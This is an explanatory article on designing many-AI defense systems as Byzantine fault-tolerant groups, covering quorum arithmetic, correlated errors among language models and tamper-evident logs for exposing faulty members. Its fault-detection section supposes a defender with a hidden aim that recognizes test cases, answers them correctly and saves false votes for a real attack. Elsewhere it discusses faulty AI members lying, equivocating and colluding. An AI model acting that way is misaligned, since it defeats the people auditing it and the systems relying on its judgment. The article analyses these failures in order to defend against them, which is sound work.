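# Outvoting and replacing a faulty member in a defense system made of many AIs

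## What a group of defensive AIs votes on, and what can go wrong with a member

A defense made of many AIs is a proposed way to protect a society from dangerous technology, such as self-spreading malware or engineered pathogens. Several AI systems, called defenders, watch the networks, laboratories and utilities that an attacker might use, and they vote on whether to act. Each defender has one vote and its own areas to watch. These areas overlap, so if a defender fails, others watching the same places can overrule it, and they can replace it if the failure lasts. The rival design is a single guardian, one AI with all the sensors and powers. It would be cheaper and would act faster, but no other system could stop it if it went wrong.

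No defense of this kind exists at the scale of a civilization. Security teams do use machine-learning models for much narrower jobs. Some models pick phishing messages out of incoming mail. Others watch the programs running on office computers and cut a machine off from the network when its behavior resembles a break-in. These monitoring models do on a small scale what a defender would do, which is take in signals, judge whether they amount to an attack, and act on that judgment. The vote among independent peers still has to come from theory and from older kinds of machinery.

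### Where the idea comes from

The defensive part of the idea goes back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about using molecule-sized machines to build products atom by atom. Drexler feared machines that could copy themselves from common materials and spread faster than anyone could stop them. He doubted that a worldwide ban would hold, because small, useful steps in biochemistry and computing lead to the dangerous technologies, and ordinary inspection could not rule out a hidden laboratory. Totalitarian policing might enforce a ban, but he thought it would be roughly as dangerous as the threat itself. He proposed an "active shield", an automated defense that works somewhat like white blood cells. He used the same term for a space-based system that would detect a mass missile launch, judge whether it was a first strike and shoot the missiles down, without daily orders from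 any general.

A shield of this kind has to keep working when its parts fail. *Engines of Creation* illustrates this with a bridge that needs five cables to stand. Each cable breaks about once a year, at random, and a crew takes a day to replace it. The book says the bridge will last about ten years with six cables and over ten million years with ten. The web edition notes that a reader found a problem in this arithmetic. If every broken cable is replaced by the next day, the figures are nearer 25 years and 30 billion years. Most of that safety comes from the repair crew. Without it, the six-cable bridge lasts about four months on average and the ten-cable bridge about ten months. A defense that can outvote its faulty members but cannot replace them has the same weakness.

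The bridge calculation also assumes that cables break independently. A dozen spare parts are useless if they share a design error. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several parts together. Drexler's remedy was design diversity, and he cited work at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which several programmers solved the same problem separately and their programs then ran in parallel and voted on the answer. He expected people to use intelligent machines as checks on one another in the same way. He based this on analogies with immune systems, police forces and courts. These analogies support the claim that such a defense is possible, but he conceded that failures in nature have also been common.

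The theory of the vote comes from computer science. A group at SRI International, a research institute in California, was working on SIFT, an aircraft computer that had to keep running when its own parts failed. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) studied what happens when a faulty processor sends different information to different processors. Traditional three-processor schemes can fail against this kind of fault, although engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, as Lamport recalls in a note on the paper.

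The problem got its present name two years later, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport thought the problem was important and that a story would draw more attention to it, so the paper describes an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors. A member with a Byzantine fault may therefore do anything, including lie, tell different members different things and collude with other faulty members.

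"The Byzantine Generals Problem", by Lamport and colleagues, sets two requirements. All loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. The paper gives exact solutions for the first requirement but leaves the second informal, because a formal version would have to define a bad plan. It relies on a majority vote, arguing that a few traitors can swing the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. This argument is less reassuring for a defense system, where one answer can be wrong even when the vote is close. If six sound defenders split three to three over whether a hospital network is under attack, a single faulty defender can make the group choose the wrong answer.

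### Putting AI modules behind a vote

The most direct way to apply these results to AI is to treat an unreliable or deceptive model as a Byzantine processor. The operator runs 3f + 1 AI modules instead of one, where f is the number of faulty modules the design must survive. A consensus layer between the modules and the outside world releases an answer only when enough modules support it. The modules should differ in their design and training, for the reason Drexler gave. The usual precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose four primary computers ran identical software, so a fifth carried independently written software as a backup against a bug shared by all four.

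An assistant built this way would have several models check a draft reply for confidential data before the user saw it. A swarm of drones would agree on a target even if a few of them were malfunctioning. The consensus layer can also track how often each module deviates from the consensus, and flag or restart any that deviate often. A restart may clear a crash or corrupted memory, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the trained model, because the module reloads the same weights.

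Surviving even one fault requires four modules, and so about four times the computation, and every decision has to wait while the modules exchange votes. The voting software also adds bugs of its own. Message traffic grows with the size of the group, and classical protocols work well up to some tens of members, which is enough for a group of seven but not for thousands. A more fundamental limit is that modules that share a flawed objective will agree on a bad decision, and the consensus layer will pass it.

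The case for this architecture rests on analogy with spacecraft and other distributed systems and on sketched applications like the two above, not on a measured gain in safety. The architecture also fits modules that check one reply, which all work from the same text, better than it fits the defenders of a society, who would each see a different part of it.

### Seven defenders and seven areas

A small invented case makes the parts of the problem easier to keep apart. Seven defenders, A to G, guard seven areas.

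| Area | What it covers | Defenders that watch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital networks | A, B, C |
| 2 | Power grid | A, D, E |
| 3 | Payment systems | A, F, G |
| 4 | Water supply | B, D, F |
| 5 | Telephone and internet | B, E, G |
| 6 | Orders for synthetic DNA | C, D, G |
| 7 | Ports and railways | C, E, F |

Three defenders watch each area, and each defender watches three areas. D, for example, watches the power grid, the water supply and the DNA orders. Any two defenders share exactly one area. This arrangement is called the Fano plane. All seven defenders vote on every question, including those about areas they don't watch. Under the 3f + 1 rule, seven is the smallest group that can tolerate two Byzantine faults.

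The layout limits how much two faulty defenders can mislead the group. Suppose that B and D are both Byzantine. They share only area 4, the water supply, where F is the third watcher. If B and D report that the water system is clean while F reports an intrusion, the four defenders that don't watch that area receive two false reports and one true one. In each of the other six areas, at least two of the three watchers are sound. The same holds for any other pair, because every pair shares exactly one area.

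A voting protocol cannot close that gap by itself. In discussing missile defense, Lamport and colleagues point out that the protocol can ensure that all non-faulty processors use the same radar reading, but the reading may be meaningless if the radar is faulty. They recommend using several radars. The three watchers per area serve the same purpose here, but an area shared by two faulty defenders would need four or five.

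### Outvoting, removal and replacement

Suppose malware is spreading through hospital networks, and a group of seven defensive AIs has to vote on whether to disconnect them. Members A, B and C report the infection. Member D is faulty and votes against disconnection, but the other six vote for it, so the group disconnects the hospitals. Outvoting a member in this way cancels its influence on one decision.

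D will still vote on the next question, and it still has whatever access it needs for its work on the power grid, the water supply and the DNA orders. The others may not know that it is faulty. Pease and colleagues state that their algorithm need not reveal which processors are faulty, and their procedure for four processors shows why. Each processor sends its own value to the other three, then passes on what it received. Each processor then has three reports of every other processor's value, one direct and two relayed. It records the value that at least two reports agree on, or a blank if no two agree. With at most one faulty processor, the sound ones always end up with identical lists, though the entry for the faulty one may be anything. The sound processors can therefore act together without having identified the faulty one.

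Removal requires identifying the faulty defender. The designer has to make sure that removal ends both its vote and its access. If D loses its vote but keeps working credentials for the power grid, it can still operate equipment there. If D loses its credentials but the others still count its vote, it can still help block a decision. Removing D also leaves areas 2, 4 and 6 with only two watchers each, and with six defenders left, the group is no longer guaranteed to survive two Byzantine faults.

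To restore what the group lost by removing D, a new defender takes over the three areas, receives the access it needs for them, and gets a vote. Until then, the group is more vulnerable to other threats, although it is safer from D.

Hardware engineers have long built single machines that detect faulty parts and allow them to be replaced. Drexler describes a computer from the company Stratus that used four processors, arranged in two pairs, to do the work of one. The machine continually checked each pair for internal consistency, and a technician could replace a failed pair while the other kept running. The designers avoided having to work out which processor was faulty by discarding the whole pair, even though that could mean throwing away a good one. This works when processors are cheap and interchangeable, which isn't true of a defender that alone understands part of a power grid.

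### Votes on actions and votes on members

The decision to disconnect the hospitals was an action vote, which determines whether the group takes a defensive step. A vote to expel D or admit its successor is a membership vote. The same seven defenders may cast both kinds, possibly over the same channels, so a designer may be tempted to use one rule for both.

An action vote during an attack may have to be made in seconds or minutes, but the group can often undo a mistake, for example by reconnecting the hospitals, though the disruption may be serious. A membership vote can usually take longer, because outvoting already limits what a single faulty member can do in the meantime. Its effects also last longer, since it determines who votes on everything afterwards. Suppose the group wrongly expels A and F, two sound defenders, while B and D are Byzantine. B and D still have one vote each, but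 they are now two of five members instead of two of seven, and the 3f + 1 rule allows only one faulty member in a group of five. Only G is left to watch the payment systems, which A and F had also watched. Once most members are faulty, the group can no longer trust a membership vote to repair anything.

### Crashes, Byzantine faults and honest errors

A defender that crashes stops taking part. If F loses power, its reports on payments, water and ports stop arriving, and the others detect the crash by waiting for a fixed time. Lamport and colleagues show that this requires the receiver to know the longest time a message can take, and the clocks of sender and receiver to agree closely. Otherwise, a slow defender can look like a crashed one.

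A Byzantine fault is harder to handle because the faulty defender keeps sending messages. D may tell A that the power grid is clean and tell E that it is infected, so that A and E each think the other is lying. If D signs two conflicting votes on the same question, which is called equivocation, the two signatures together are evidence against it. A fault can be Byzantine whatever its cause. It may come from a random malfunction or, in a case that Lamport and colleagues mention, from a person using a working processor to disrupt the system. For an AI defender, the possible causes would include an intruder who has taken over its inputs and a hidden aim left by training.

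The classical theory does not properly account for honest error. Suppose E, which watches the ports, mistakes a routine software update for an attack and votes to shut the ports down. It has followed every rule and sent the same vote to everyone, but it is wrong. Majority voting as Lamport and colleagues describe it assumes that all nonfaulty processors produce the same output from the same input. But two sound AI models can read the same data and disagree, so a dissenting vote does not by itself indicate a fault. The dissenter may even be the only defender that is right, if the other six learned from similar data and therefore make the same mistake.

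This can help a Byzantine defender avoid detection. If D casts one wrong vote, sends the same vote to every other defender and attaches a plausible reason, its behavior in that vote looks exactly like E's.

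## Set the size of the group and the number of votes needed

Before the defenders can vote, a designer must choose the number of defenders (N), the number of Byzantine faults the group must survive (f), and the number of matching votes that makes a decision binding (q). Any q defenders that cast matching votes form a quorum. The 3f + 1 rule follows from two requirements on q.

### Deriving the 3f + 1 rule

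The group must never issue two conflicting orders. Suppose that one quorum signs an order to disconnect the hospital networks while another signs an order to keep them connected. Each quorum contains q of the N defenders, so the two have at least 2q − N members in common. Those members signed both orders, and only a Byzantine defender does that. If the overlap is larger than f, at least one of its members must be honest, meaning that it follows the voting rules, so the two orders cannot both exist. The designer therefore needs

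2q − N > f

The group must also be able to decide when its faulty members stay silent. Only N − f defenders then vote, so

q ≤ N − f

Together, these conditions require q to be greater than (N + f)/2 and at most N − f. This is possible only when N is greater than 3f, so the group needs at least 3f + 1 members.

For the seven defenders A to G with f = 2, the threshold q must be exactly 5. Avoiding conflicting decisions requires 2q > 9, so q must be at least 5, and q can be at most 5 if the group is to decide when two members don't vote. Suppose the designer chose four instead, and B and D are Byzantine. A and C believe that the hospitals are under attack and vote for disconnection, E and F disagree and vote against it, and B and D sign both orders. Each order then has four signatures, so the hospitals receive two valid but conflicting orders. With a threshold of five, the two orders would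 need six honest signatures between them, but there are only five honest defenders, and each signs only one order. With a threshold of six, B and D could block every decision by not voting.

With eight defenders, the group can still survive only two faults, and it needs six votes. Surviving three faults takes ten defenders and seven votes. A defender that has crashed or is out for replacement also casts no votes, so it counts toward the same fault limit.

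### When fewer votes are enough

A simple majority is enough when defenders may crash but never lie. Two quorums need only one member in common, because no defender signs two conflicting orders. In a group of seven, four votes meet that condition, and the group can still decide with three defenders down.

A majority can also be enough when only one of the two outcomes needs an order. If the hospitals stay connected unless a quorum tells them otherwise, there is no opposing order for B and D to sign. A majority is also enough if all votes go to a single trusted counter that accepts one vote from each defender and announces one result. In either case, requiring four votes out of seven would withstand even three Byzantine defenders, because those three cannot reach four votes alone and the four honest ones can. But whoever controls the counter controls the outcome, so the system again depends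 on a single guardian, though one with a smaller role.

Some steps need no vote. If B finds malware on one hospital laptop, it can cut that laptop off by itself, because the step disrupts little, affects only that laptop and is easy to reverse, while waiting for other defenders would give the malware time to spread. A faulty B could then cut off laptops at will, so the designer has to cap what a defender may do alone, for example by limiting how many machines it can isolate in an hour.

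For larger steps, raising the threshold makes the group less likely to act wrongly but more likely to fail to act when it should. Suppose, for example, that all seven defenders are sound, that each has a 10% chance of seeing an attack that isn't there and a 10% chance of missing a real one, and that their errors are independent.

| Votes needed | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Chance of failing to act on a real attack |
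|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring five votes instead of four makes wrongful action about fifteen times rarer and missed attacks about nine times more common. That may be worthwhile for shutting down a hospital network, but probably not for holding back a suspicious order of synthetic DNA, where a false alarm delays the order by a few days and a missed attack could start an epidemic.

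The figures get worse if B and D are Byzantine and stay silent during a real attack. All five other members must then recognize the attack, and with a 10% miss rate each, at least one fails to do so 41% of the time. The classical rule doesn't account for these misses because it assumes that honest members reach the right answer.

### Honest defenders that give the wrong answer

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) drops that assumption. It describes a group of AI validators that check changes to a company's cloud systems. An operator asks to give a service account write access to a production system that it could previously only read. Every validator receives the same request, follows the voting rules and signs a single vote on time. A quorum approves the change, even though the change breaches a security boundary. None of the validators lied or crashed. The paper calls their mistake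 an epistemic fault, the same kind of honest error that E made over the software update at the ports.

Their model adds two numbers. Up to e honest members may endorse the same wrong action. Up to u honest members may fail to give a usable vote for a right one, because they reject it, abstain, run out of time or return an answer that the system cannot match to the others. The threshold then has to meet three conditions:

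- q > f + e, so that Byzantine and mistaken members together cannot carry a wrong action;
- 2q − N > f, so that two conflicting decisions cannot both pass;
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a right action can still pass.

Honest but mistaken members don't change the classical condition for preventing conflicting decisions, because they never sign two conflicting votes.

Suppose one of seven defenders is Byzantine and one honest member gives no usable vote, so f = 1 and u = 1. Avoiding conflict requires 2q > 8, so q must be at least 5, and for right actions to pass, q can be at most 7 − 1 − 1 = 5. The Byzantine defender and three mistaken ones can then give a wrong action only four votes, but a fourth mistaken defender would let it pass.

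The same arithmetic gives the other choices open to a group of seven:

| Byzantine faults (f) | Votes needed (q) | Honest members that may fail to back a right action (u) | Honest members that may endorse a wrong one (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The bottom row is the classical design. It survives two Byzantine defenders only if every honest defender recognizes the attack and votes in time. That is a demanding requirement for AI models, so a designer who expects honest mistakes may prefer to plan for one Byzantine fault and keep the five-vote threshold. To survive two Byzantine faults and one honest lapse, the group needs nine defenders and six votes. In general, N must exceed both 3f + 2u and 2f + e + u. When 3f + 2u is the larger, tolerating each further lapse requires two more defenders.

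A more cautious designer could treat every mistaken member as Byzantine and apply the old rule to the total. As He and Yu show, this works but uses more defenders than necessary. Surviving one Byzantine fault and three mistaken endorsements would take 3 × (1 + 3) + 1 = 13 defenders instead of seven.

Both e and u are statistical estimates. He and Yu define e as a number of mistaken endorsements that the group has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding on a stated kind of task, and they define u in the same way. Their paper gives no measured values for a real group, only a made-up example with seven validators and f = 1. If the validators are seven copies of one model, with assumed values of e = 5 and u = 2, the threshold would have to be seven votes to block wrong actions, but the group could count on only four votes to pass right ones, so no threshold works. A mixed group with e =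 2 and u = 1 works with a threshold of exactly five votes.

The model also assumes that every member judges the same evidence. The seven defenders don't meet that assumption, because those that don't watch an area depend on reports from those that do. Suppose B and D falsely report an intrusion in the water supply, F reports that all is well, and A, C, E and G believe B and D. The order to shut down the supply then passes with six votes out of seven. Four of those votes are honest errors, twice as many as the design can survive. He and Yu warn that shared evidence can matter more than differences between models, since a poisoned source can mislead validators that would otherwise have disagreed. The rest of the group should therefore see the raw sensor data wherever possible, as well as the watcher's conclusion.

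### What more votes cannot fix

Adding copies of a model that is already in the group cannot reduce the risk of a wrong action below the chance that the copies all fail together. Suppose that five of the seven defenders run the same model, and that in 1% of cases the model mistakes a harmless update for an attack. All five copies then vote for the same wrong action, and five votes are enough to act, so the group acts wrongly at least 1% of the time. Adding a hundred more copies would not lower that 1% minimum, as long as the copies could still reach the threshold by themselves.

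This suggests limiting how many defenders may run the same model. With f = 1 and q = 5, the limit should be three, because three copies and one Byzantine defender have only four votes between them. With f = 2, the limit is two. A limit on how many seats one supplier may hold could be calculated the same way, and would also restrict the supplier's power over the vote.

He and Yu also prove that agreement alone cannot establish that a decision is right. The defenders could receive identical readings from the hospital networks on two days, one day because of an attack and the other because of an unusual but harmless update. They would cast the same votes with the same signatures each day, so any rule based only on the votes would produce the same decision and be wrong on one of the days. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because even a unanimous vote of all seven would look the same on both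 days.

A guarantee therefore needs something besides the votes. He and Yu list an automatic test of whether the action is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, and a measured limit on how many honest members will endorse a wrong action. A defense system could sometimes use an automatic test, such as running a suspicious program on an isolated machine to see whether it spreads. There is no comparable quick test for whether an order of synthetic DNA is part of a weapons program, so there the group would depend heavily on a measured value of e.

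### How often AI models make the same mistake

Drexler's remedy for common-mode failure was to have separate teams design the parts. In 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* appeared, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that, as He and Yu recount, showed that separately written versions of a program can still fail together. The remedy is more doubtful for language models than it was for those programs, because different companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods.

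The largest set of measurements comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on the leaderboard with 349 models, where random guessing would give 13%, and 60% on the one with 71 models, where guessing would give 33%.

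Models agreed on their errors more often when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. A Google model and a model from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. An auditor who checked only the suppliers' names would have counted them as independent.

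These rates describe tests with several wrong answers to choose from. A vote on whether to disconnect the hospitals has only one wrong answer, so any two defenders that are wrong automatically agree. The designer needs to know whether they are wrong on the same occasions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that, for questions with two possible answers, captures exactly this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

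(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

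Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Hard questions explained little of the trend. The study used only multiple-choice tests, and developers have since released much stronger models, so it is uncertain how far the trend has continued. If it has, a designer who fills all seven seats with the best available models may be choosing the ones most likely to fail together.

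*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) shows the effect on a majority vote among 15 models answering legal questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not be used to identify which one. For comparison, if 15 voters were independent and each was right 80% of the time, their majority would be right on more than 99% of yes-or-no questions.

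Many models can all make the same error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, on a test of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six more, 36 of them did. These results call for some caution, because a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern. But on the question where all 37 agreed, a group of defenders drawn from those models would have had no dissenter.

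The evidence is mixed. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one strong model produce 12 candidate answers to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On every benchmark that left room for improvement, choosing by agreement among several different models worked best of the methods tested. In the most striking case, it picked a right answer 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for the strong model's own most frequent answer and 30.0% for a single model acting as a judge. The paper attributes the gain to models making different errors, and finds that shared errors put a lower limit on the failure rate.

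The form of the question probably explains part of the difference from the Colombian result. Models can get an open-ended reasoning problem wrong in many ways, so those that fail tend to give different answers, and agreement suggests that an answer is right. When a legal question has a tempting wrong option, the models that fail tend to choose it. A yes-or-no vote on a well-disguised attack is closer to the legal question. It may therefore help to have each defender also name the malware, the machines it has reached and how it got in, because mistaken defenders would then be more likely to contradict one another.

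Discussion before a vote can create shared errors. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small language models exchanged views on factual claims. With some models, the groups came to agree confidently on false claims, and who could talk to whom had little effect on a group's final view. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, so the result may not apply to them. A simple precaution is to have each defender record a signed first vote before it reads the others' arguments. An auditor can then check whether a unanimous decision was already unanimous before the discussion.

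### What seven correlated votes are worth

A designer can use correlation to turn these shared errors into a number of votes. The correlation between two members' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the members always err together. For two equally accurate models answering yes-or-no questions, ρ equals the measure in the worked example above, so models that are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were unrelated, have ρ = 0.5.

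If every pair among n members has the same correlation, the variance of their average vote is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single vote. With m independent votes, it would be 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For seven votes, the effective number is 7/4, or 1.75, at ρ = 0.5, 2.8 at ρ = 0.25, and about 4.4 at ρ = 0.1. Adding members soon helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand defenders are worth slightly less than two.

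*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves a similar limit for the error rate itself. In its model, each AI has a hidden score on each question, made up of a part shared by all the AIs and a part specific to that AI. An AI errs when its score falls below a cutoff. If the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5 and each AI is right 90% of the time, the paper's formula gives an error rate of 3.5% for an infinitely large group, even with the best possible way of combining the answers. If the errors were independent, the rate would fall to zero.

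In the same model, a hidden correlation of 0.5 changes the table of thresholds for seven sound defenders. When five votes are needed, the chance of acting on a false alarm rises from 0.018% to about 2.5%, and the chance of missing a real attack rises from 2.6% to about 9%. At this accuracy, a hidden correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25 between the errors themselves, so it is not extreme. The protection against wrongful action suffers most because it depended on five defenders rarely being wrong at once.

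Neither calculation can replace a measurement of e. Both assume that all pairs are equally correlated, and He and Yu point out that pairwise correlation does not determine how often a whole quorum fails. Two groups may have the same individual error rates and the same correlations, yet one may be much more likely to have five members wrong together, the rare case that shuts down a hospital by mistake.

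### Mixing suppliers

Mixing models from different suppliers may prevent some of these shared errors, even if the individual models are less accurate. Turkmen and colleagues give an example using a question about nerve cells from a medical test. Four models from four companies, averaging 72% accuracy, reached the right answer by majority vote. A stronger group, averaging 81% and made up mostly of GPT models, got it wrong because nearly all of them made the same mistake. This is one question picked to illustrate the point. They also show that if errors were independent, choosing the most accurate models would always be best, so any benefit from mixing models comes from its effect on shared errors.

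He and Yu (2026) ran a more complete test in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, where they built a mixed panel of AI validators to check changes to cloud systems. Each proposed change receives a risk score based on how much it affects, how hard it would be to reverse, how sensitive the data is and how much evidence is missing. A higher score brings in more validators, requires more weighted approval and allows less correlation between any two validators. The panels in the experiment had two, four or seven members. Validators in certain specialist roles could veto a change if they were confident enough that it was unsafe.

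The researchers generated 500 scenarios and kept 120 unsafe and 250 safe ones for the main test, running each five times:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One AI agent | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better than the single agent at stopping unsafe changes, while the mixed panel let through only about two of 600. The median decision time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk, which is fast enough for many action votes.

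The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of diversity. All the copies ran on a compact, fast model, while the mixed panel could also use two leading general-purpose models, so part of its advantage may come from better members. When the researchers dropped the diversity requirements and kept the rest of the design, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 6.9%. That increase may be closer to what diversity contributed. Giving every validator the same generic role raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%, so the instructions mattered as well as the model's supplier. The scenarios were synthetic, and the researchers who labeled them had also designed the system.

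When the results were resampled with different levels of correlation imposed on the validators' failures, the mixed panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes at zero correlation, 0.8% at 0.5 and 8.4% at full correlation. Designers of a defense system should expect less favorable conditions than those in the main test, because attackers will look for cases that fool several models at once.

The veto and the trusted gate in this design both need care if the group may contain Byzantine members. One faulty defender can block every action the veto covers, whatever the threshold. The panel relies on the gate to check the votes and carry out the change, so the gate plays the same role as the single counter described earlier.

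A mixed group can do more harm than good. He and Yu note that some of the more unusual members may lack the tools or knowledge to judge a case, and so abstain or time out more often. That lowers e but raises u. With seven defenders, f = 1 and q = 5, the group can tolerate only one unusable vote, so replacing two strong but similar defenders with two weak but different ones could leave it unable to act. In their model, variety counts only if measurements show that e or u falls.

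Combining different kinds of checks may help more than combining different brands of AI model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of AI agents, recommends using models together with human review and rule-based checks. It also advises treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign. Fixed rules were the worst at stopping unsafe changes in the cloud experiment, but they don't share a language model's training, so they may make different mistakes. An auditor would also have to test whether they do.

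To estimate e, the auditor gives the whole group cases with known answers and counts how many honest members endorse each wrong action. To estimate u, the auditor counts the missing or unusable votes on right actions. The auditor can also change one thing at a time, as He and Yu suggest, such as the model, the supplier, the instructions or the data source, to find out which differences reduce shared errors. Their proposed tests include poisoned evidence shared by all members and traps aimed at one family of models. Results from routine cases are weak evidence of how the group will perform on cases that an attacker has chosen.

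The number of trials limits how low an error rate a test can show. If a group makes no wrongful decisions in 500 independent trials, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate on such cases is below about 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a wrongful decision.

The estimates also go out of date. He and Yu suggest a typical limit of 30 days, and withdrawing the estimates immediately if a model, tool or data source changes. Until the auditor has new figures, they would raise the threshold to N − f, which is six votes for the seven defenders with f = 1, or refer decisions to people. During an attack, one silent Byzantine defender and one honest mistake are enough to stop the group from reaching six votes, and people may take hours over a decision that the defenders could have made in seconds.

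## Establish that a defender is faulty and not merely in the minority

Suppose D has been on the losing side in nine of the last ten action votes. D may be faulty, or it may have been the only defender that was right. Its defeats don't show which, even though the other six defenders agreed with each other.

A lone dissent is weaker evidence of a fault when the other defenders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose seven defenders split 6–1 on a yes-or-no question where both answers were equally likely beforehand, and each defender is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the dissenter is right in about one such split in 59,000. But if the six learned from similar data, and this makes them all wrong together in 1% of cases while the seventh is still right 90% of the time, the dissenter is right in about one split in seven. A rule that expels frequent dissenters would tend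 to remove the member that protects the group from shared errors.

### What each kind of evidence proves

The group therefore needs evidence from outside the vote count. The available kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed, conflicting votes on one question | Someone holding the defender's key broke the voting rules | The cause may be a stolen key or a botched restart |
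| Failure on test cases with known answers | The defender judges cases of that kind badly | Some failures happen by chance, and a deceptive defender may recognize the tests |
| Outcomes that later settle a vote | The defender was wrong on a real case | They come late, and many votes never get one |
| Anomaly alerts | The defender's behavior has changed | Updates and unusual traffic also set them off |
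| Disagreement with the majority | Either the defender or the majority is wrong | The majority may share an error |

Conflicting signatures are the only item that justifies removal by itself. Once a defender has signed two conflicting votes, nobody can rely on its signature until someone finds out why. It might, for example, have restarted from an old backup with no record of its first vote. An outsider can also check the two signatures without trusting any defender, so this evidence would hold even if most of the group were faulty.

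An auditor can also test a single defender with the cases with known answers that measure the whole group's mistakes, by mixing them into the defender's ordinary work. A sound defender that gets 10% of such cases wrong has about a 1% chance of failing six or more out of 20. Failing that many is evidence of a fault, but an auditor who tested all seven defenders every month would still see about one sound defender a year fail that badly by chance. A second test with new cases would clear nearly all of those sound defenders. The cases have to look like real work, because a defender with a hidden aim could otherwise recognize the tests, answer them correctly, and save its false votes for a real attack.

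Later outcomes concern real votes, so a defender cannot prepare for them in the same way. Investigators may find that E's alarm about the ports was a mistake. For many votes, though, the group never finds out who was right. When it blocks an order of synthetic DNA, it may never learn what the customer intended. The auditor also has to record when a dissenter turned out to be right, or the record will only count against the dissenter.

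### Logs that expose rule-breaking

Conflicting messages from a defender can prove it faulty only if somebody sees both. If D tells A and E different things about the power grid, neither message looks suspicious by itself. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that collects such messages and uses them as proof that the sender is faulty.

In PeerReview, each computer, or node, logs every message it sends or receives. Each log entry has a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the entry and from the previous entry's hash:

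h<sub>k</sub> = H(h<sub>k−1</sub> || s<sub>k</sub> || t<sub>k</sub> || H(c<sub>k</sub>))

Here H is the hash function, s<sub>k</sub>, t<sub>k</sub> and c<sub>k</sub> are the entry's number, type and content, and || means the parts are joined. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. A node attaches a signed copy of its latest hash to each message it sends, which commits the node to everything in its log up to that point. The receiver answers with a signed hash of its own, so neither side can later deny the exchange.

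Each node has a few other nodes as witnesses. Any node that receives a signed hash from D passes it to D's witnesses, which ask D for the log entries that connect the hashes they hold. If D kept one log for A and another for E, it cannot produce a single chain that contains both hashes, and the witnesses have proof that it kept two logs. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that such evidence resolves disputes in which two nodes accuse each other.

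The witnesses also replay the log. They feed the logged inputs to a trusted copy of the software that the node is supposed to run, and compare its outputs with those in the log. Any difference exposes the node as faulty. If a node fails to answer, the witnesses mark it as suspected until it does, because a slow network looks the same as a refusal.

In PeerReview, no sound node ever exposes another sound node as faulty. Reputation systems, which score members by what the others report about them, lack that protection. Haeberlen and colleagues note that a coalition of faulty nodes can use such a system to denounce a sound node. PeerReview can miss a fault if the faulty node's witnesses are all faulty too. With seven defenders and at most two Byzantine faults, two witnesses per defender are enough, because a faulty defender can have at most one faulty witness.

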